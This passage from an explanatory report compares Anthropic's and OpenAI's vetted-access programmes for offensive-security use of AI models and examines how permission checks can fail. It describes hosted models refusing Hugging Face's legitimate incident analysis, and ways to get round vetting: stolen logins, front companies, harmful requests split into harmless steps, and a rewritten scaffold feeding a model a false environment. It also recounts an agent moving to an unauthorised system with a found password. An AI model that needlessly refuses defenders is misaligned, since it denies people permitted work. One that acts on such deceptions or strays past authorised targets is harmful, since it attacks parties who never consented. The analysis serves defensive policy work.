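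Most security professionals would now apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* instead. Since October it has offered three levels of access to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. It is for testing firms and in-house teams, with up to 75 users each.
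- **Specialized Access** covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue, mainly for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced authorised testing. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Users need Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that solved AISI's hardest range. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and organisations can use it through OpenAI's API only from IP addresses registered in advance.

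| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals for defensive work; only organisations for penetration testing | Individuals for Blue; only organisations can apply for Red |
| What it checks | Photo ID or business registration; for testing teams, also qualifications or past work, and security controls | Identity, intended use and the organisation's security work; for individuals, also a hardware security key |
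| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, depending on the tier | Fewer refusals on selected models; specialised models under Red |
| What it records | Keeps data to monitor misuse, with human review of automated flags; some organisations have an exemption | Approval brings no automatic exemption from data retention |
| How access ends | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies | OpenAI can revoke it over eligibility or policy; individuals lose it if they switch off required security settings |

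Approval does not remove every limit. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks in every tier. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, even for approved users.

Many of the conditions protect accounts from theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes one such rule for individuals, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. A criminal who can't pass the checks might try to steal the login of someone who has, or pay a front company to apply, as the Maza member hoped to do. He would still be in a weaker position than someone with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, because the developer could notice what he was doing and cut him off the same day.

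#### Could Gannet's operator get in?

The consultant who runs Gannet for the parcel company would need Anthropic's Red Team Access, so she would have to apply as a business. One recent credit in her firm's name for reporting a catalogued vulnerability could be enough evidence, and the flaw in the label-printing program might earn her one. A small firm that has no such credit, listed accreditation or membership of a recognised industry body needs at least two testers with offensive-security qualifications, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and proof of recent work. A consultant working alone could not meet the two-tester requirement, whatever her skill.

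She would then need a second approval, because the first covers only work on her own organisation's systems and independent research such as bug bounties. Anthropic allows a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work before the client receives it. Her test for the parcel company could qualify if she checks the report herself.

Harrow would find it harder to sell Gannet as a hosted service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves, although customers of some third-party platforms can apply for their own approval. OpenAI bars approved organisations from passing Daybreak on to customers, and refers companies to a separate partner programme if they want to serve outsiders.

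### What an application can prove

Identity is the easiest thing to establish. Individuals who apply to Anthropic must have a physical passport or other government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Employers are also fairly easy to check, through company registers, e-mail domains and published accreditations. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

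A stated purpose is much harder to verify. A past test report can show that a team has done legitimate work, but not what it will do in future. Irregular points out that people can disguise a harmful request by claiming to test their own system, or by splitting it into steps that each look harmless. It recommends granting access provisionally and reviewing how people use it. That should work better than relying on the application alone, at least where the developer keeps usage records.

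Permission to test a particular target is even harder to check, because sellers and developers approve an account, but the permission applies to someone else's network, often for a few nights. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI allows tests of systems the user doesn't own if the owner has explicitly agreed, and makes the user responsible for staying within that permission. Neither company's published conditions include a technical check of the target before a run.

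An approved tester could therefore point an agent at a company that hasn't agreed to be tested. The developer might notice the misuse from her prompts and would know whom to report, which should deter testers with a business to lose. But the developer can't tell from an internet address whether its owner has signed a contract for the test.

### Proof of ownership before each run

Commercial website scanners often require customers to prove that they control a domain. The service generates a random code, the customer puts it in the domain's public settings or on a page of the site, and the scan starts only if the service finds it there. A hosted Gannet could make the same check before every run, which would stop a stranger from ordering a test of the parcel company's shop.

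The check would also catch some honest mistakes, such as the made-up target in Anthropic's evaluations that shared a real company's name. The evaluators could not have put a code on that company's domain, so a service that required one would not have started.

But control of a domain is not the same as permission to attack everything connected to it:

- The person who can edit a website may have no authority to approve a penetration test.
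- The company's server may belong to a cloud host, whose rules also apply.
- Machines inside a private network often have no public domain, so the service would need another way to check them.
- Someone who has already hijacked the domain can pass the check.
- An agent can start on a verified system and move to an unverified one, as Gannet did when it found the route-planning supplier's password.

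Two additions would help with most of these problems. Before starting, the service could require a permission signed by the client that names the tester, the systems, the dates and the forbidden methods. Throughout the run, it could also block connections to any unlisted system, including connections made from inside the client's network.

Only a company that controls the agent's network connection can enforce such rules reliably. If an operator runs Gannet's published scaffold on her own computer, Anthropic or OpenAI receives text but doesn't carry the traffic to the target. A dishonest operator could rewrite the scaffold to replace the victim's name with that of a practice network, and the evaluation incidents showed that a false description of its environment can mislead a model. Requiring proof of ownership therefore works well for a hosted testing service, but much less well for a developer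 that supplies only the model.

### When safeguards stop defenders

Hugging Face found in July 2026 that a model's safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack. After the break-in by OpenAI's agent, Hugging Face's security team first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

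The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys it mentioned, inside the company. This would have been an advantage even if a hosted model had complied with the team's requests. It matters to testers too, because their clients may not want a model developer to store a record of their security weaknesses.

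Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code during an incident (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His company had a commercial interest in open models, but it had also just met the problem he described. The incident doesn't support David Sacks's broader argument that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without difficulty. Refusing to examine malicious code can be wrong when an investigator sends it but right when someone else does, and Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

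OpenAI and Anthropic offer incident responders a verified route, although Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, complained in July that no leading provider did, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. OpenAI's programme had already existed for months by then, and Anthropic's Defense Access now lists incident response among its uses. But these routes help only companies that apply before they need them. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick for a review but would still be slow during an intrusion that unfolds over a weekend.

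OpenAI (2026) replied by adding Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and encouraging other defenders to apply. Applying early is sensible, though approved users still run into refusals. Both companies acknowledge this and ask customers to report when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that can run on their own machines. Large security teams should probably both apply for trusted access and prepare a model of their own.

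Vetting can also fail through administrative error. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that it would restore their access. Its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A tester who lost access this way during a job would have little recourse.

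### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced models. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to these models. Choosing whom to admit is difficult for the developers because new firms lack the evidence that makes an applicant easy to trust, such as accreditations, a long record and well-known clients.

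Sellers of testing tools have made similar choices before. MDSec, which sells Nighthawk, a rival to Cobalt Strike, says the product's high price and minimum number of users make vetting easier because mostly serious, established teams enquire. People publicly criticised the company for this. Price is a poor test of honesty, since a successful ransomware gang can afford more than a small consultancy. Anthropic's evidence rules are fairer because a small firm can satisfy them with qualified staff and a year of real work.

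Defenders at small organisations have a different worry. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that the big developers probably wouldn't help anyone outside the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and asked whether a small open model would be enough to analyse such an attack. Another replied that four small computers could run GLM-5.2 without great expense. The exchange is anecdotal, but the question is reasonable for a company with neither an AI budget nor a place in a programme.

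Researchers outside the United States face further obstacles. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A German team that tests power grids could get Anthropic's highest tier only through a decision involving the US government. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations. The Glasswing programme's newer members come from more than fifteen countries, but a foreign company that depends on one of these models also depends on US government decisions.

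The developers answer that many people don't need special access. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. It has also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security and a separate scheme for state and local governments. According to StateScoop, the government scheme provides publicly available models and is separate from Glasswing. This helps a town that has never scanned its software, but it does less for an independent tester whose work an ordinary model refuses and who can't get Red Team Access as an individual.

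### How much open-weight models leave for vetting to do

A person who fails every check can still download a model. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. The total is a poor guide to how many could run a serious attack, because the labels indicate whether a model refuses requests, not how well it carries them out.

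George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that open-weight models are now almost as good as the leading closed ones and available to anyone regardless of intent. The best open models still trail the closed ones by some months, so vetting can delay attackers' access to an ability, but not for much longer than that unless open models stop catching up.

The delay helps less against some attacks than others. An attacker can carry out something like the JadePuffer operation with last year's model. Breaking into a network as well defended as AISI's hardest range currently takes one of the best closed models, so the checks on those models matter more to a bank than to the owner of a neglected server.
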